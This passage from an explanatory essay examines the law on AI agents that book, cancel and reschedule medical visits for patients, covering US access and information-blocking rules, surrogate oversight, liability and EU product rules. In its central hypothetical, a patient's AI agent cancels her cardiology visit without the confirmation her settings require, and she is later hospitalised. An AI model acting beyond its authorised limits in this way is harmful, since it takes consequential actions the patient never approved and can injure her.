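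**Fairness.** Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that people with weaker AI agents lose out in negotiations against stronger ones, and they concede there is no easy remedy. Booking a visit seldom involves negotiation, but patients with AI agents have an advantage in getting cancelled slots. A ban on agents would remove that advantage but restore the older one held by patients with a relative free to call the clinic every morning. Limits on held appointments, and openings kept for people who telephone, seem better than a ban.

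There is a good case for letting registered AI agents read records and reschedule visits. The case for letting them handle cancellations and refills is weaker until hospitals can reliably check with the patient.

### What the law requires of hospitals and platforms

No US rule gives AI agents a general right to access other parties' computer systems. The leading lawsuit, which concerns shopping, is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser has an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that on March 9 a federal judge found strong evidence that Perplexity lacked authorization and barred it from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. Amazon had sent Perplexity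 a letter telling it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on August 4. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court treated the assistant as a tool, so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, and Perplexity was unlikely to have broken either law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that the ruling was still in place on September 10. The case went back to the lower court.

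A hospital could argue that the ruling does not cover Ana's AI agent. Comet runs on the user's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions and never contact Amazon directly. But one of OpenAI's dots has its own computer, so the computer that accesses the hospital's portal may belong to the operator. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court was answering a new question on the facts presented.

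The ruling also does not require anyone to give AI agents access. As Rijo notes, Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and a hospital can do the same for its portal. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on access, but it is not legally binding.

Federal rules on information blocking give Ana a firmer claim to her records. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, health-care providers and makers of certified record software may not interfere with access to electronic health information, unless another law requires them to or an exception applies. A provider breaks the rule only if it knows that its conduct is unreasonable. The security exception covers measures that the hospital applies consistently in response to a specific risk. A hospital that let every app except AI agents fetch records would probably struggle to qualify for this exception.

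In December 2025 the federal health-technology office proposed stating explicitly that "access" includes access by automated means, such as autonomous AI. With or without that change, the rules concern health information. A list of next week's open appointments is not health information about Ana, so a hospital that lets her AI agent read her lab results could still refuse to let it book an appointment.

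### How courts and regulators police surrogates

Surrogates get little routine supervision. Inés files no reports about her decisions for her mother, Ana, and no official reads Ana's chart to see whether Inés followed her wishes. The Uniform Law Commission's Act relies on the people around the patient to object. Ana's sister or doctor could ask a court to block one of Inés's decisions, or to stop her from acting as surrogate if she is endangering Ana or cannot carry out her duties. Arguing for an end to treatment is not in itself evidence of danger, which protects surrogates from relatives who simply disagree with them.

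Any "person" with an ongoing professional relationship with the patient, such as someone who has supported her decisions, may also go to court. Since "person" covers businesses, the operator of an AI agent that helped Ana understand her options could arguably ask a judge to overrule her daughter. The drafters very likely did not intend this, and a judge might well read the words more narrowly.

Under the Act, a patient can recover at least $25,000 from anyone who intentionally forges a directive, coerces her into making or revoking one, or hides a directive or its revocation to frustrate her wishes. This provision also applies to a "person", which includes companies. If Ana dismissed Inés in a chat and the operator deliberately hid this from Ana's doctors to defeat her wishes, Ana could sue. A software fault that lost the message would not count, because the provision requires intent.

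Courts supervise guardians more closely than other surrogates, usually through annual reports, but many courts lack the staff to check the reports. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians over two decades. In 20 closed cases it examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states under false identities, one with a dead person's Social Security number, and none of the states caught them.

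These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. When the same office returned to the subject in 2016, it found too little data to estimate how common abuse by guardians was. Even less is known about health-care agents and default surrogates, who do not report to a court.

England has a dedicated regulator, the Office of the Public Guardian. It registers lasting powers of attorney, which are not valid until registered, and investigates complaints about the attorneys who hold them. It supervises deputies more actively and usually requires regular reports from them. If it finds abuse, it can ask the Court of Protection to remove the attorney or deputy. Ill-treating or willfully neglecting someone who lacks capacity is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. But no one routinely reviews an attorney's decisions about treatment, so England's system also depends on someone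 noticing a problem and complaining.

Bad treatment decisions are especially hard to detect. Misuse of money shows up in bank statements, but a son who refuses an operation for his mother to protect his inheritance can give exactly the same reasons as one who is honoring her wishes. The Act also makes him harder to sue, because a surrogate is immune for any decision made in a good-faith effort to follow the patient's wishes or interests, and according to the comment, the decision need not be reasonable.

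An AI agent's errors should be easier to count, because the operator and the clinic each keep a log of every request. A regulator could compare the logs and publish, say, the number of wrong cancellations per 100,000 bookings. This would not reveal subtler failures, such as a ranking of cardiologists that favors those who pay for placement.

### Who pays for a wrongly cancelled visit

Suppose Ana is well and types "clear my Tuesday, I'm exhausted". She means lunch and a haircut. Her AI agent also cancels Tuesday's cardiology visit, although her settings require it to ask her first. The next opening is three months away. Five weeks later, fluid builds up in her lungs and she spends nine days in the hospital.

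If the AI agent is legally Ana's tool, the clinic can treat the cancellation as her own act, and she may owe a late fee. If the agent told her about the cancellation that evening and she ignored the message for five weeks, courts in most states could also reduce any compensation she wins.

Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model statute on electronic contracts, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. This would help if Ana herself had pressed "cancel" instead of "confirm" on a clinic website with no second screen. It fits the cancellation in her case badly, because her own software made the mistake. Even if it applied, it would only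 give her back the appointment or the fee, and would not pay for nine days in the hospital.

Another rule in section 10 could help her more. If two parties agree on a security procedure to catch errors and only one follows it, the one that did can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. So if Ana and the clinic had agreed that every cancellation needs a code from her phone, and the clinic's system accepted one without the code, she might be able to treat the visit as never cancelled. This would help her little once she is in the hospital, but it gives clinics a reason to follow their own checks.

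The clinic's best defense is that it received a properly authorized request. That defense fails if Ana's token allowed the AI agent to move visits but not to cancel them. Even if the token allowed cancellations, a court might ask whether a careful cardiology clinic would have telephoned a heart-failure patient who cancelled and did not rebook.

The Act's immunity for good-faith reliance probably would not protect the clinic. The immunity covers a health-care decision made for the patient "by another person". Software is not a person, and if the cancellation counts as Ana's own act, no other person made the decision. If the operator made it, the operator is a "person", but the clinic would have to show that it reasonably believed a company could make health-care decisions for her. A booking platform has even less protection, since the immunity is for health-care professionals and institutions.

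**The operator** built the software that skipped the confirmation, so Ana's strongest claim is against it. She could argue that it was negligent, with its log as her main evidence. Its terms of service probably cap its liability, but courts in many states will not enforce a cap against gross negligence, and some are reluctant to enforce one for physical injuries.

She could also claim that the AI agent was a defective product, which in many states would not require her to prove carelessness. American courts are divided on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only insofar as it concerned the app's design and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. A skipped confirmation step looks like a design problem.

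Whoever she sues, Ana must prove that the cancellation caused her harm. Suppose experts agree that the cardiologist would have had a 40 percent chance of noticing the swelling and preventing the hospital stay. Under the ordinary rule she gets nothing, because the visit probably would not have helped. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, mostly in claims against doctors. If one of those states extended this compensation to claims involving software, and her losses were $100,000, she might recover $40,000.

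### The new European rules

Ana would have an easier claim in the European Union. A directive adopted in 2024 makes companies liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It covers software however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. AI agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, but a later update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules. EU countries have to write the directive into national law, so details and timing may differ a little between them.

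A patient must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But a court may presume defectiveness or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence. The company cannot exclude or limit this liability in its terms of service, so the cap in the operator's contract would not limit a claim for Ana's injury.

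The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a late fee. Its recitals state that information is not a product. A patient may therefore have a clearer claim if her AI agent cancels a visit than if it wrongly tells her she can skip it, although the harm is the same. European courts will have to decide whether advice that software generates for one person counts as information or as the operation of a defective product.

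### Whether good-faith immunity should extend to operators

If Inés had authority and cancelled the same visit, sincerely believing that her mother would have wanted that, the Act would protect her from liability. An operator might ask for the same protection, arguing that its software was also trying to do what Ana wanted.

The reasons for protecting Inés mostly do not apply to an operator. She is an unpaid relative making a painful choice with no clear right answer, and the fear of a lawsuit might lead her to refuse the role or agree to every treatment. An operator is a business that can buy insurance, spread the cost of errors over millions of subscribers and correct the fault for all of them. Its agent's tasks usually have a right answer, such as whether Ana wanted the visit cancelled. Good faith would also be an almost useless test, because software faults rarely involve bad faith. Since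 the immunity protects even unreasonable decisions, extending it to operators would leave them little legal reason to be careful.

The best argument against full liability is that it could drive out cheap or free AI agents, which may be the only ones poorer patients can get. Capping liability for fees and wasted trips would address much of that concern. The cap should not cover physical injury, because that is where uncompensated patients have the most to lose.

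Clinics have a better case for protection. A clinic that checks a signed delegation, stays within its limits and tells the patient about anything serious through a separate channel has done about as much as anyone could expect. Without some assurance that this is enough, hospitals have a strong reason to choose Safdar's first option and block every AI agent. The protection should also cover a clinic that refuses a request because it reasonably suspects a fault or an impostor, as long as it tells Ana promptly, since she may be counting on the refill.

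Operators deserve something like Inés's immunity for one act, pausing the AI agent. Suppose the person Ana has named reports that Ana is confused, and the operator pauses the agent, but the report turns out to be mistaken and a booking falls through. An operator that could be sued for every unnecessary pause might ignore such reports, and the agent would then keep ordering drugs for a patient who can no longer check them. The law could protect an honest pause as long as the operator told Ana about it immediately and let her object.
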